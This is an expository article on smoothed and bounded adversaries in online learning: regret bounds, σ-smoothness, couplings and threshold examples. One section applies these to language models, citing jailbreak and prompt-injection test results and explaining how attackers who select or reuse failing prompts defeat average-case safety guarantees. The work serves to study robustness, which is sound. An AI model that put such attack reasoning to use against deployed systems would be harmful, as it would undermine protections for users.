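# Smoothed and bounded adversaries: guarantees between random and worst-case inputs

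## Random inputs, worst-case inputs and the gap between them

A guarantee for a learning system is a claim about how often the system will err, given some assumption about where its inputs come from. Learning theory has mostly used two such assumptions: that every input is a random draw from a fixed distribution, or that an opponent chooses every input without restriction. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2018) suggested in *Online Learning* that neither assumption is reasonable in the real world, and researchers have since built a range of models in between, which give the opponent limited freedom.

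### The prediction game

Inputs are *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed) when they all come from one fixed distribution and no draw depends on any other. Emails picked at random from a year's archive are an example. A *worst-case adversary* is an opponent who can choose any input at every step.

Both cases fit into a single game, online prediction, in which inputs arrive one at a time. *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (Blanchard and Kpotufe, 2025) defines the game over T rounds. In round t, the adversary chooses a distribution, and the environment draws an input xₜ from it. The learner sees xₜ and predicts a label ŷₜ, either 0 or 1. The environment then reveals the true label yₜ, and the learner suffers a loss of 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 otherwise. A worst-case adversary can choose the input itself by putting all the probability on one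 point. In the i.i.d. case, the adversary must use the same distribution in every round.

The number of mistakes is a poor measure of a learner, since the labels may contain noise that no rule could predict. Researchers therefore fix a class of rules F, such as all straight-line separators, and measure *regret*, which is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed rule in F.

Regret = Σₜ 1[ŷₜ ≠ yₜ] − min over f in F of Σₜ 1[f(xₜ) ≠ yₜ]

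Here 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The learner succeeds if regret grows more slowly than T, so that the excess loss per round shrinks towards zero.

In the *realizable* setting, some rule in the class labels every input correctly, so the best rule has no loss and regret equals the number of mistakes. The *agnostic* setting does not guarantee such a rule, and Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) point out in *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* that a learner there has to randomize. An adversary can choose an input on which two rules in the class disagree and present it in every round with whichever label the learner did not predict. A deterministic learner then errs in all T rounds, while one of the two rules errs at most T/2 times, so regret is at least T/2.

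An *oblivious* adversary fixes its choices in advance, while an *adaptive* one responds to what the learner does. Rakhlin and colleagues proved that a completely unrestricted adversary always has an optimal strategy that ignores the learner's moves, so adaptivity makes no difference to the best achievable regret in that setting. The distinction does matter under some restrictions, and Blanchard and Kpotufe give cases in which adaptive adversaries are strictly harder to learn against.

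### Threshold rules and random inputs

The standard example of the gap between random and worst-case inputs is threshold rules on the interval from 0 to 1. Each rule has a cut-off a and labels an input x as 1 if x ≥ a and 0 otherwise.

A class is learnable from i.i.d. data exactly when its *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is finite. A class *shatters* a set of points if its rules can label those points in every possible way, and its VC dimension d is the size of the largest set it shatters. Thresholds shatter a single point, since a cut-off on one side of it gives 1 and a cut-off on the other side gives 0. They cannot shatter two points, because no cut-off gives 1 to the lower point and 0 to the higher, so d = 1 for thresholds.

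Thresholds are easy to learn from random data. Let the learner place its cut-off at the lowest input labelled 1 so far, and predict 0 below it. This learner errs in round t only if the new input has true label 1 and lies below every earlier input with that label. All t inputs are independent draws from the same distribution, so the newest is no likelier than any other to be the lowest one with label 1, and the chance of an error is at most 1/t. Over T rounds the expected number of mistakes is at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T, which is less than eight for a thousand rounds and less than fifteen for a million, whatever the distribution and wherever the true cut-off lies. The same pattern holds more generally. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) write in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* that, with i.i.d. inputs, a learner that follows the best rule so far typically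 makes a number of mistakes that scales with the VC dimension.

### Threshold rules and a worst-case adversary

Now let an adversary choose the inputs. In every round it presents the midpoint of the interval in which the cut-off could still lie, waits for the prediction, and declares the opposite label to be the true one. The first four rounds against some deterministic learner might go like this:

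| Round | Input | Prediction | True label | Where the cut-off can still lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 to 1/2 |
| 3 | 3/8 | 1 | 0 | 3/8 to 1/2 |
| 4 | 7/16 | 0 | 1 | 3/8 to 7/16 |

The interval halves each time but never becomes empty, so some threshold rule agrees with every label the adversary has declared. The game stays realizable, yet the learner is wrong in all T rounds.

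Randomizing the learner's predictions only halves the number of mistakes the adversary can force. The adversary can choose each label by tossing a fair coin and again move to the midpoint of what remains. No learner can predict a fair coin, so every learner makes T/2 mistakes in expectation, the same as guessing blindly, while the best threshold makes none. The adversary can toss all its coins before the game begins, so it can be oblivious and force these mistakes without seeing the learner's predictions.

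Part of that power comes from precision. By round 21 the adversary must place its input inside a window less than a millionth wide, so a less precise adversary cannot continue. The rest comes from the learner not knowing which inputs are coming. In *transductive* learning, a version of the game, the learner sees the whole list of inputs before making any prediction. *A Trichotomy for Transductive Online Learning* (2023) gives an adversary for this version that presents the midpoint, then the quarter points, then the eighths, and forces one mistake in each batch. On N points that gives about log₂ N mistakes instead of N. The adversary can hardly do better, because thresholds can label N known points in only N + 1 ways, and a learner that predicts with the majority of the labellings consistent with the answers so far eliminates at least half of them with every mistake.

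The *Littlestone dimension*, which Nick Littlestone introduced in the 1980s, plays the role for worst-case inputs that the VC dimension plays for random data. Its definition uses binary trees with an input at each node and two branches below it, labelled 0 and 1. The class shatters such a tree if, for every path from root to leaf, some rule in the class gives all the labels along that path. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree that the class shatters. An adversary can walk down this tree, always taking the branch that the learner did not predict, and force one mistake per level. For thresholds, the tree of repeated midpoints can be arbitrarily deep, so the dimension is infinite; *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) gives the short proof.

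Littlestone also showed that the best mistake bound for deterministic learners in the realizable setting equals the Littlestone dimension. His Standard Optimal Algorithm keeps every rule that fits the labels so far, splits these rules into two groups by the label they give the new input, and predicts the label of the group with the larger Littlestone dimension. If the surviving rules have dimension D, the two groups cannot both have dimension D, since joining their trees under the new input would make a tree of depth D + 1. Each mistake therefore lowers the dimension of the surviving rules by at least one. The analysis by Filmus and colleagues implies that randomization can at most halve the best mistake bound.

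The VC dimension never exceeds the Littlestone dimension, since a shattered set becomes a shattered tree if each level of the tree uses one point from the set at all its nodes. The Littlestone dimension can be infinite even when the VC dimension is finite, as it is for thresholds on the real line. One class with finite Littlestone dimension is the set of rules that give label 1 to at most k inputs, where a learner can predict 0 for every new input and make at most k mistakes. Blanchard and Kpotufe call such classes "somewhat contrived".

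Computers store numbers to finite precision, which limits how many mistakes the adversary can force. For thresholds the limit is small. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (Daga and Ramu, 2026) cites a result of Maass and Turán that on a grid of n points binary search is optimal and the adversary can force exactly log₂ n mistakes, rounded down. With 64-bit numbers that is 64 mistakes. For larger classes, finite precision is less reassuring. With majority voting over any finite class, the number of mistakes is at most log₂ of the number of rules, and for a neural network with a billion 16-bit weights this bound is 16 billion. Goel and colleagues call worst-case bounds of this kind "often vacuous in practice". The network's true worst-case number of mistakes may be far lower, but nobody has a practical way to compute it.

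The VC dimension of such a network may be enormous too. With random inputs, however, one can do without the theory and simply measure.

### What each extreme means for a deployed system

Let B be the set of prompts on which a language model fails, and let μ be the distribution from which its testers sample prompts. An *average-case* guarantee bounds μ(B), the probability that a sampled prompt is in B. Testers can get this guarantee easily, however complicated the model is. If n prompts sampled independently from μ produce no failures, then μ(B) is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. A *worst-case* guarantee requires B to be empty.

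A user looking for failures does not sample from μ. If μ(B) is one in a million, that user may need some time to find a member of B, but can then submit it repeatedly. μ(B) therefore does not limit how often the model fails for them.

Developers' own tests show how far apart the two kinds of number can be. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language model Claude Fable 5.1 reported harmless responses to 99.53 percent of a fixed set of harmful requests on the company's consumer site, and to 94.67 percent when the model ran without the site's standing instructions. Tests of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an AI agent reads during a task, show the gap more clearly. On a fixed benchmark of known attacks, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded in 0.3 percent of cases in coding tasks. Anthropic also tested an automated attacker that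 the security firm Gray Swan had trained on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. With 200 attempts per scenario, it succeeded at least once in 31 of the 40, and in 18 of the 40 when Anthropic switched on detectors for injected instructions.

The comparison is imperfect because the scenarios differ and the adaptive attacker had many more attempts. Anthropic also notes that real attackers usually cannot practise on the exact system they mean to attack, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. But the company warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security".

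OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes a similar distinction for *jailbreaks*, inputs that get a model to give help it was trained or filtered to refuse. It reports both a refusal rate on a fixed set of prompts and the model's success rate as a function of the number of attempts an attacker gets. If the attacker gets n attempts, the model counts as successful only if it withstands all n. OpenAI cautions about its separate alignment tests that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

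A worst-case guarantee for a language model can't be checked by trying every input, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ different prompts of 100 tokens each. A proof could in principle cover all of them at once, but it would need a precise definition of failure, and no such definition exists for most of what people ask of a language model. Refusing every request would satisfy a guarantee never to give harmful help, but it would also make the model useless.

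### Ways to weaken the adversary

What remains is to promise something about every adversary of a limited kind. Researchers have tried several limits:

- A cap on concentration stops the adversary from making any event much more probable than it is under a reference distribution such as μ.
- A cap on edits makes the adversary start from an ordinary input and change only a little of it, such as a few words or the shade of some pixels.
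- A cap on computation admits only those attacks that an efficient program could carry out.
- A cap on attempts or money lets the attacker try anything, but only so many times or at so much expense.

All of these restrict how the adversary arrives at an input but leave the labels unrestricted, for good reason. Rakhlin and colleagues studied a hybrid adversary that must draw its inputs from a fixed distribution but can pick the worst label each time. They found that the difficulty of the problem depends on how the inputs are generated, however the adversary picks the labels.

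Another approach is to require less of the learner by letting it abstain. Goel and colleagues let an adversary insert any number of correctly labelled inputs into an i.i.d. stream, and they do not penalise the learner for abstaining on those inputs. If the learner knows the distribution behind the stream, its mistakes plus its abstentions on the i.i.d. inputs grow only as d² log T, and the bound does not depend on the Littlestone dimension. However, the learner may abstain on exactly the inputs an attacker cares about, which is more acceptable in a medical adviser than in a spam filter.

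Any limit on the adversary must hold for real attackers and give a stronger guarantee than the average-case one. A theorem about an adversary who edits three words does not cover one who rewrites the prompt. A very tight limit may permit only adversaries that barely differ from random sampling, in which case the theorem adds little to a test on sampled prompts. Loosening the limit can raise the bound on the failure rate to 100 percent, which guarantees nothing.

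## The smoothed adversary: a cap on concentrating probability

The cap on concentration comes from research into why some algorithms run much faster in practice than theory predicts. The best-known case is the simplex algorithm, which Dantzig introduced in 1947 for linear programming. A linear program maximizes a linear quantity, such as profit, under linear constraints, such as limits on labour and materials. The constraints enclose a many-sided solid. The algorithm moves from one corner to a neighbouring corner with a better value, and stops when no neighbouring corner is better. For almost every fixed rule for choosing the next corner, mathematicians have built inputs that require exponentially many steps, yet the algorithm has remained the most popular method for decades.

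Earlier researchers had proved that simplex is fast on average over random linear programs. In *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms* (2004, first presented in 2001), Spielman and Teng found this unconvincing because the linear programs people solve in practice may look nothing like random ones. They let an adversary choose any linear program, added a little Gaussian noise to its numbers, and took the expected running time over the noise. The *smoothed complexity* is the largest expected running time the adversary can force. They proved that, for one version of simplex, it grows only polynomially with the size of the program and the inverse of the noise level. Smoothed analysis becomes worst-case analysis when there is no noise and average-case analysis when the noise swamps the original numbers.

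A shorter paper of the same title, also by Spielman and Teng, describes the idea with a graph. If you plot the running time against the input and blur the plot slightly, the smoothed complexity is the highest peak that remains. The plot for simplex has tall peaks, but they are so narrow that blurring flattens them.

An average-case result could not have shown this. A small perturbation keeps the input close to the adversary's choice, and in an average-case analysis the inputs near that choice have an exponentially small total probability. An algorithm could be slow on all of them with almost no effect on the average.

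Rakhlin and colleagues applied the idea to online learning in 2011. In the threshold game, the adversary wins by presenting ever more precise midpoints, and they called infinite precision "an unreasonable assumption on the power of a real-world opponent". In their version, the adversary still picks a point each round, but random noise shifts it before the learner sees it. If the noise is a thousandth of the interval wide, the midpoint strategy works for about ten rounds. By then the range that could contain the cut-off is narrower than the noise, which begins to push inputs outside that range. Even noise that is exponentially small in the number of rounds makes thresholds learnable.

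### The definition

Noise is only one way to stop an adversary from aiming precisely. Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2020), in *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning*, restricted the adversary's distribution directly. Let μ be the base distribution, and let D be the distribution that the adversary chooses for its next input. D is *σ-smooth* if, for every event A,

D(A) ≤ μ(A)/σ

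where σ is a number above 0 and at most 1, and an event is any set of possible inputs. No event can then be more than 1/σ times as likely as it is under μ. Put differently, the density of D relative to μ never exceeds 1/σ. A σ-smooth adversary must obey this cap in every round, given everything that has happened so far.

The 2020 paper took μ to be the uniform distribution, but the definition works for any base distribution. The definition also covers the noisy threshold game. The noise there is uniform over a thousandth of the interval, which gives the input a density of 1,000 relative to the uniform distribution, so the adversary is 0.001-smooth, apart from small corrections at the ends of the interval.

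The adversary can still base each new D on all earlier inputs, predictions and labels, so its inputs may depend heavily on one another. It can also give them any labels.

At σ = 1 the cap becomes D(A) ≤ μ(A) for every A. The same must hold for the complement of A, which gives D(A) ≥ μ(A), so D equals μ and the inputs are i.i.d. As σ falls, the adversary gains options. Suppose μ picks an email uniformly at random from an archive of a million:

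- With σ = 0.5, the adversary can discard any half of the archive and send a random email from the rest.
- With σ = 0.001, it can choose any 1,000 emails and send one of those at random.
- With σ = 0.000001, it can send whichever single email it wants, so it is a worst-case adversary within the archive.

Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty proved in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (2021) that, on a finite set, every distribution that is σ-smooth relative to the uniform one is a mixture of uniform draws from subsets containing at least a fraction σ of the inputs. On a continuous interval, a single point has probability zero under the uniform distribution, so the adversary cannot pick an exact point for any positive σ.

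### From a tested failure rate to an adversarial one

If a fixed system fails on a set of inputs B, its failure probability on inputs drawn from μ is ε = μ(B). Applying the definition with A = B shows that the system fails on a σ-smooth input with probability at most ε/σ. If ε is one in a million and σ is one in a thousand, the adversary can raise the failure probability to at most one in a thousand. This bound holds in every round regardless of what happened earlier, so the expected number of failures over 1,000 rounds is at most one, even against an adaptive adversary.

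For a fixed system, this bound is the best possible without further assumptions. The adversary can choose a set that contains B and has total probability σ under μ, then draw from μ restricted to that set, which makes the system fail with probability exactly ε/σ. If ε is at least σ, the adversary can draw from B alone and make the system fail every time. In the archive example, a spam filter that misjudges 1,000 of the million emails gives no protection against a 0.001-smooth adversary, because the adversary can draw every email from those 1,000.

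The bound also implies that the number of samples needed to guarantee a given failure rate grows in proportion to 1/σ. After n samples without a failure, testers can put ε below about 3/n, so they need about 300 to show a failure rate below 1 percent on ordinary inputs. To show the same against a 0.001-smooth adversary, they need ε below one in 100,000, which takes about 300,000 samples.

### Smoothness and selection

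We can interpret a value such as σ = 0.001 in terms of how many random inputs an attacker can choose from.

Suppose an attacker draws N inputs independently from μ and submits the one most likely to cause a failure. The submitted input can lie in an event A only if at least one of the N draws does. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances (the union bound), so the distribution D of the submitted input satisfies D(A) ≤ Nμ(A), and the attacker is 1/N-smooth. *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (Block and Polyanskiy, 2023) uses this fact for any selection rule. The bound holds even if the attacker has a perfect copy of the system and tries every candidate on it first.

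If N is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, the exact chance that at least one draw causes a failure is 0.0009995, and the bound is 0.001.

The converse is nearly true as well: a σ-smooth input can almost always pass for a selection from a moderate number of ordinary draws. The proof uses *rejection sampling*, a method that von Neumann published in 1951. Given a σ-smooth distribution D, it proceeds as follows:

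1. Draw k inputs independently from μ.
2. Accept each one with probability σ times the density of D relative to μ at that input. The density is at most 1/σ, so this number never exceeds 1.
3. If any draws pass, submit one of them at random.
4. If none passes, draw the input from D directly.

A given draw lies in A and passes with probability σD(A). If A is the set of all inputs, this probability is σ, so a draw passes with probability σ. A draw that has passed therefore lies in A with probability σD(A)/σ = D(A), so the submitted input has exactly the distribution D. All k draws fail with probability (1 − σ)ᵏ, so a σ-smooth input lies among k draws from μ with probability at least 1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ.

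For σ = 0.001 and a 1 percent chance of a miss, k is about 4,600. In the archive example, the adversary picks 1,000 emails and sends one of them at random. If someone draws 4,600 random emails from the archive, there is a 99 percent chance that at least one is among the adversary's 1,000. Sending one of those matches at random gives the same distribution as choosing from the 1,000 directly.

This construction is a *coupling*. It generates two random objects together, here the adversary's input and the k draws, so that each has the right distribution when viewed alone. The 2021 paper by Haghtalab and colleagues introduced this coupling for a uniform base. *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (Block, Dagan and colleagues, 2022) gave the simpler proof above, which works for any μ. It also showed that no coupling can guarantee a smaller chance of a miss. If D is μ restricted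 to a set of probability σ, all k draws fall outside that set with probability (1 − σ)ᵏ, and they then miss the adversary's input, which is always inside it.

The two directions require different numbers of draws. An attacker who chooses from 1,000 draws is 0.001-smooth, but imitating every 0.001-smooth attacker takes 4,600 draws for a 1 percent chance of failure, or 6,900 for a 0.1 percent chance. The gap grows only with the logarithm of the precision required, so for most purposes one can treat 1/σ as the number of random candidates from which the attacker chooses.

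The coupling extends to many rounds by repeating the construction in each round with whatever D the adversary has just chosen. Over T rounds, the chance of any miss is at most T(1 − σ)ᵏ. With 1,000 rounds and σ = 0.001, keeping that chance to at most 1 percent requires a k of about 11,500 per round. So with at least 99 percent probability, every input the adversary sends belongs to a pool of about 11.5 million independent draws from μ.

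The draws in this pool are independent, while an adaptive adversary's inputs can depend on each other in complicated ways. Suppose an algorithm fails only when too many inputs land in some small set. Replacing the adversary's inputs with the larger pool can only raise the number in that set, so an upper bound for the pool also holds for the adversary. Researchers can then use standard tools for i.i.d. data, and many regret bounds against smoothed adversaries depend on this replacement.

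The pool also resembles the list of inputs that a transductive learner sees in advance. *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Han and colleagues, 2022) uses this resemblance in a learner that draws its own candidates from μ as stand-ins for future inputs, although the adversary's next input may not be among them.

### Where the cap stops being useful

Consider an attacker who writes the first 20 tokens of a prompt exactly as it wishes and leaves the rest to chance. Let μ be the uniform distribution over token strings, with a vocabulary of 50,000. Under μ, a prompt begins with those 20 tokens with probability 1/50,000²⁰, or about 10⁻⁹⁴. Under the attacker's distribution it does so with certainty, so σ can be no larger than 10⁻⁹⁴. The bound degrades quickly well before that point:

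| Tokens the attacker fixes | Largest possible σ | ε/σ when ε is one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.000001 |
| 1 | 0.00002 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2,500 |
| 20 | about 10⁻⁹⁴ | about 10⁸⁸ |

If a system fails once in a million random prompts, letting the adversary fix two tokens raises the bound on its failure probability above 1, where it gives no information. With 20 fixed tokens, testers would need more than 10⁹⁴ samples without a failure to recover a useful bound. Guarantees are better for a learner that sees the correct label after each round, because some regret bounds depend on 1/σ only through its logarithm, which is about 216 for 20 fixed tokens.

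Dimension causes the same trouble when inputs are lists of numbers. Suppose the adversary picks a centre and Gaussian noise moves the input away from it. The natural base is a Gaussian with the same spread around a fixed centre, but Block and Polyanskiy point out that the input's density relative to this base has no finite cap. In one dimension, with a spread of 1 and a shift of m, the relative density at a point x is exp(mx − m²/2). This grows without limit as x moves in the direction of the shift, so the adversary is not σ-smooth for any σ.

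A wider base distribution μ makes the ratio finite, but still very large in high dimensions. If μ has twice the spread of the noise, its density at its own centre is half that of the noise in each dimension. Even if the adversary does not shift the centre, the relative density there is 2ⁿ in n dimensions. With 100 dimensions, σ is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) states more generally that a fixed density can dominate a Gaussian with unknown mean only up to a constant that grows exponentially with the dimension. Noise that gives a large σ for a single number therefore gives a σ close to zero for an image with thousands of pixels. Block and Polyanskiy address this by replacing the strict cap with weaker measures of how far D may stray from μ.

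Reusing a successful prompt also violates the smoothness assumption. An attacker might find a harmful prompt by sampling 1,000 prompts from μ, which is 0.001-smooth behaviour the first time. If the attacker then sends the same prompt again, the second input is certain given the first, though its probability under μ may be extremely small. A smoothed adversary has to select from fresh draws in each round. The definition therefore rules out finding one failure and reusing it, which is the tactic that makes a low average failure rate so little protection. Blocking exact duplicates does not restore the assumption, because the attacker can send near-copies, and all the near-copies of one long prompt may together have a tiny probability under μ.

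Spielman and Teng could justify their noise by noting that most real problems come from data with measurement errors, but a person typing a prompt faces no such noise.

### Choosing the base distribution

Uniformly random token strings are gibberish that no user would type, so a more realistic base distribution might give a larger σ. Let μ be the distribution of real prompts to a chatbot, and suppose one prompt in 10,000 opens with the attacker's 20 tokens because they form a stock phrase. If the attacker continues the prompt as those users do, the attacker is 0.0001-smooth, and a system with an ε of one in a million fails at most 1 percent of the time. The attacker fixes 20 tokens under both base distributions, but σ is 90 orders of magnitude larger under this one.

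However, no base can do this for every opening. There are about 10⁹⁴ possible openings of 20 tokens, and their probabilities under μ add up to at most 1, so some must have a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴ or less, whatever μ is. A well-chosen base helps only against attackers whose openings its designers could roughly predict.

Developers might try to predict attacks by adding known ones to the base. If half of the new base comes from ordinary prompts and half from a collection of attacks, an attacker who picks at random from the collection is 0.5-smooth, and one who picks the best of ten random attacks is 0.05-smooth. But ε must now be the failure rate under the new base. If the system fails on 10 percent of the attacks in the collection, ε is at least 5 percent, and the bound for the best-of-ten attacker reaches 100 percent. For the attacker who picks at random, the bound is the failure rate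 on ordinary prompts plus the failure rate on the collection, and testers could measure both directly without using smoothness.

The guarantee also does not cover inputs that μ never produces. If μ(A) = 0, the definition forces D(A) = 0 for every σ. The formal definition in Blanchard and Kpotufe makes this an explicit condition on the adversary's distributions. So even as σ approaches 0, the smoothed adversary becomes a worst-case adversary only on inputs that μ can produce. When μ is an archive of past emails, the guarantee does not apply to any newly written email, which has probability zero. Nor does it apply to a prompt in a cipher that appears nowhere in the test distribution. Using a language model as the base avoids exact zeros if the model assigns every string some positive probability, but for strange strings that probability may be so small that ε/σ is useless again.

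These difficulties have led researchers to ask whether a learner needs to know μ at all. *Sequential Probability Assignment against Smoothed Adversaries with Unknown Base Measure* (2026) notes that much of the literature assumes a known base, often one the learner can sample from. In *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning*, Voitovych, Block and colleagues (2026) object that the choice of any particular μ "is often hard to justify" and give a learning algorithm that needs neither μ nor σ. *Agnostic Smoothed Online Regression with Adversarial Responses* (2026) likewise assumes only that some suitable base exists.

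Requiring only that μ exists is much weaker than requiring the learner to know it. If an attacker has K possible strategies, each is 1/K-smooth relative to the average of all K, and the learner doesn't need to know that average. This helps a system that keeps learning from correct labels, but it doesn't help someone testing a finished system, because ε is a failure rate under a particular μ, and a tester who cannot sample from μ cannot measure it directly.

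## What can be learned against a smoothed adversary

A fixed system fails on the same set of inputs B in every round, so an adversary who can reach part of B can keep causing failures. A learner that sees the correct label after each round can change whenever it errs, so the adversary then has to find new inputs that cause errors. The threshold game shows how much this helps.

### Thresholds with a smoothed adversary

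Let μ be the uniform distribution on [0, 1], and suppose that some threshold rule agrees with every label. The learner tracks the interval in which the threshold can still lie. Only one label is possible for an input outside that interval, but an input inside it splits the interval in two, and the learner then predicts the label that would leave the larger part. If the prediction is wrong, only the smaller part remains, so every mistake at least halves the interval.

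A worst-case adversary can keep choosing inputs inside the interval however narrow it becomes, but a σ-smooth adversary's input lands in an interval of width w with probability at most w/σ. After log₂(T/σ) mistakes, the width is at most σ/T, so each later input lands inside with probability at most 1/T. The learner therefore makes at most one further mistake in expectation.

For a million rounds and σ = 0.001, 30 mistakes narrow the interval enough that at most one more is expected, so the expected total is at most 31. About ten of the 30, log₂(1/σ), come while the adversary can still aim accurately at midpoints. The other 20 or so, log₂ T, allow for inputs that land in the narrowing interval by chance. If σ is 10⁻⁹⁴, as for the attacker who fixes 20 tokens of a prompt, the bound rises only to about 333 mistakes.

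### A bound for every class with finite VC dimension

Rakhlin and colleagues had shown in 2011 that a good strategy for thresholds exists, without constructing one, and left open whether other classes with finite VC dimension behave the same way. The 2021 paper by Haghtalab and colleagues settled the question. For any class F of VC dimension d, they give a learner whose expected regret against any adaptive σ-smooth adversary is at most of the order of

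√(Td ln(1/σ)) + d ln(T/σ)

up to further logarithmic factors. The adversary may choose the labels freely. Any class that is learnable from i.i.d. data is therefore learnable against a smoothed adversary too, whatever its Littlestone dimension.

For a million rounds and d = 10, ignoring constants, regret with i.i.d. inputs is of the order of √(Td), or 0.3 percent of rounds. The smoothed bound is about 0.9 percent at σ = 0.001 and about 4.9 percent at σ = 10⁻⁹⁴. These figures show how the bound grows and do not predict an error rate. Papers also differ in what they put inside the logarithm. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (2025) states the bound as √(Td log(T/σ)), which gives 1.4 and 4.8 percent for the same values of σ. Regret counts only the excess errors over the best rule in F, which may itself be wrong in a third of rounds.

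No learner can do much better in general. Suppose μ is uniform over 1/σ points. Every adversary on those points is σ-smooth, even one that picks each point exactly. Thresholds on 1/σ points have Littlestone dimension about log₂(1/σ), so the best regret against a worst-case adversary grows as √(T log(1/σ)). Splitting the points into d equal groups, with a separate threshold on each, gives a class of VC dimension d and regret of order √(Td log(1/(dσ))), which matches the lower bound that Haghtalab and colleagues proved.

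### How the proof works

The learner in the proof replaces F with a finite list of rules called an *ε-cover*, where ε is a small number. Every rule in F has a proxy on the list that disagrees with it only on inputs with total probability at most ε under μ. For thresholds and a uniform μ, about 1/ε rules are enough, with cut-offs spaced ε apart. A class of VC dimension d always has a cover of at most (41/ε)ᵈ rules.

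The learner then runs *Hedge*, a standard method for combining the predictions of N rules. Every rule starts with weight 1. In each round the learner picks a rule at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follows its prediction. It then multiplies the weight of every rule that erred by e^(−η), where η is a small positive number. If the best rule errs L times, the total weight never falls below e^(−ηL). The more likely the learner is to err in a round, the larger the share of the total weight that round removes, and this limits the expected number of mistakes to at most about L + (ln N)/η + ηT/2. The best choice of η makes the excess over L about √(2T ln N). Hedge needs no assumption about the inputs. With N = (41/ε)ᵈ, its regret against the best rule on the list is on the order of √(Td ln(1/ε)).

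The best rule in F may not be on the list, and its proxy may do worse. The set where the two rules disagree has probability at most ε under μ, so a σ-smooth input lands in it with probability at most ε/σ. For a rule fixed in advance, using the proxy therefore adds at most Tε/σ expected mistakes, which is at most one if ε = σ/T.

However, the best rule is not known until the game ends. An adaptive adversary might choose inputs on which one of the infinitely many rules disagrees with its proxy unusually often. When inputs are independent, VC theory limits how often this can happen for all rules at once. Haghtalab and colleagues extend this to adaptive adversaries by using the coupling to replace the T inputs with the larger pool of independent draws from μ. This can only increase the number of disagreements, so a limit for the pool also applies to the inputs.

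The pool has 10 ln(T)/σ draws per round, or about 138,000 in the example with σ = 0.001. The learner never makes these draws, which exist only in the proof. When ε is about dσ/T, ignoring logarithmic factors, the proxies add on the order of d ln(T/(dσ)) mistakes, which gives the second term of the regret bound.

### Why the bound depends only on the logarithm of 1/σ

The ratio ε/σ also appeared in the bound for a finished system, where ε is a failure rate that testers can only measure. In the regret proof, the learner chooses ε, which is the fineness of the cover. Making ε ten times smaller multiplies the number of rules by 10ᵈ, but Hedge's regret depends on the logarithm of that number, which grows by only d ln 10. The learner can therefore shrink ε in proportion to σ. For σ = 10⁻⁹⁴ it needs an ε of about 10⁻⁹⁹, which no amount of testing could establish as a failure rate.

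The regret bound guarantees less in return. It limits the total number of excess mistakes, but not when or on which inputs they occur. At 4.9 percent of a million rounds, that total can be as high as 49,000.

It also requires the correct label after every round, which many deployed systems never get. Block and colleagues studied a setting with less feedback, the *contextual bandit*, in which the learner chooses one of several actions and observes only the result of that action. They give an efficient learner whose regret per round still shrinks to zero against smoothed inputs. But they assume that the average loss of each action follows some function in the class, so the adversary cannot choose the outcomes freely.

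### What efficient algorithms can achieve

Hedge stores a weight for every rule in the cover. With d = 10 and ε = 10⁻⁸ (roughly the value for σ = 0.001), the bound on the cover's size is about 10⁹⁶ rules, more than any computer could store.

Researchers have therefore looked for learners that need only an *empirical risk minimization* (ERM) oracle, a routine that takes labelled examples and returns the rule in F with the fewest errors on them. For neural networks, ordinary training does this approximately. An adversary can exploit a learner that simply follows the oracle's answer in each round, because a single new label can change which rule is best. The *follow the perturbed leader* method makes the choice of rule more stable by adding random noise to the data before calling the oracle.

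In 2022 two groups independently adapted this method to smoothed adversaries. The learner of Haghtalab and colleagues draws extra inputs from μ, labels them at random, and uses the oracle to find the best rule on the real and invented examples together. It calls the oracle once per round, and its regret is on the order of √(Td/√σ). Block and colleagues gave their invented inputs random Gaussian weights and proved a bound of about √(Td/σ). With a million rounds, d = 10 and σ = 0.001, the two bounds are 1.8 and 10 percent of the number of rounds, compared with 0.9 percent for Hedge. At σ = 10⁻⁹⁴ both bounds exceed the number of rounds, so they guarantee nothing.

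Some of this loss is unavoidable. Block and colleagues considered learners that use the oracle and commit to a rule from F before seeing each input. They proved that such a learner cannot guarantee regret below T/200 for every class if its total running time is less than about 1/√σ. The proof again uses a set of 1/σ points, on which a smoothed adversary is as strong as a worst-case one. An earlier result had shown that an oracle does not make learning fast against worst-case adversaries. The limit is about 32 steps for σ = 0.001, which is no obstacle, but 10⁴⁷ steps for σ = 10⁻⁹⁴. A learner would therefore need unrealistic computing power to achieve the logarithmic bound when σ is tiny.

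### Learning without knowing the base distribution

All the learners so far use μ, either to build a cover or to draw extra examples. Block and colleagues proved that a learner that doesn't know μ can have regret of T/2 on thresholds when T is at most 1/σ.

The coin-tossing adversary for thresholds shows why. It tosses T coins in advance, which fixes the sequence of midpoints it will present. Let μ be uniform over those midpoints. Each has probability 1/T, so the adversary is 1/T-smooth even though it picks every input exactly. Over 1,000 rounds, a learner that does not know μ makes 500 mistakes in expectation. A learner that knows μ knows the 1,000 possible inputs, so it can at least halve the set of possible labellings with each mistake and make at most nine mistakes.

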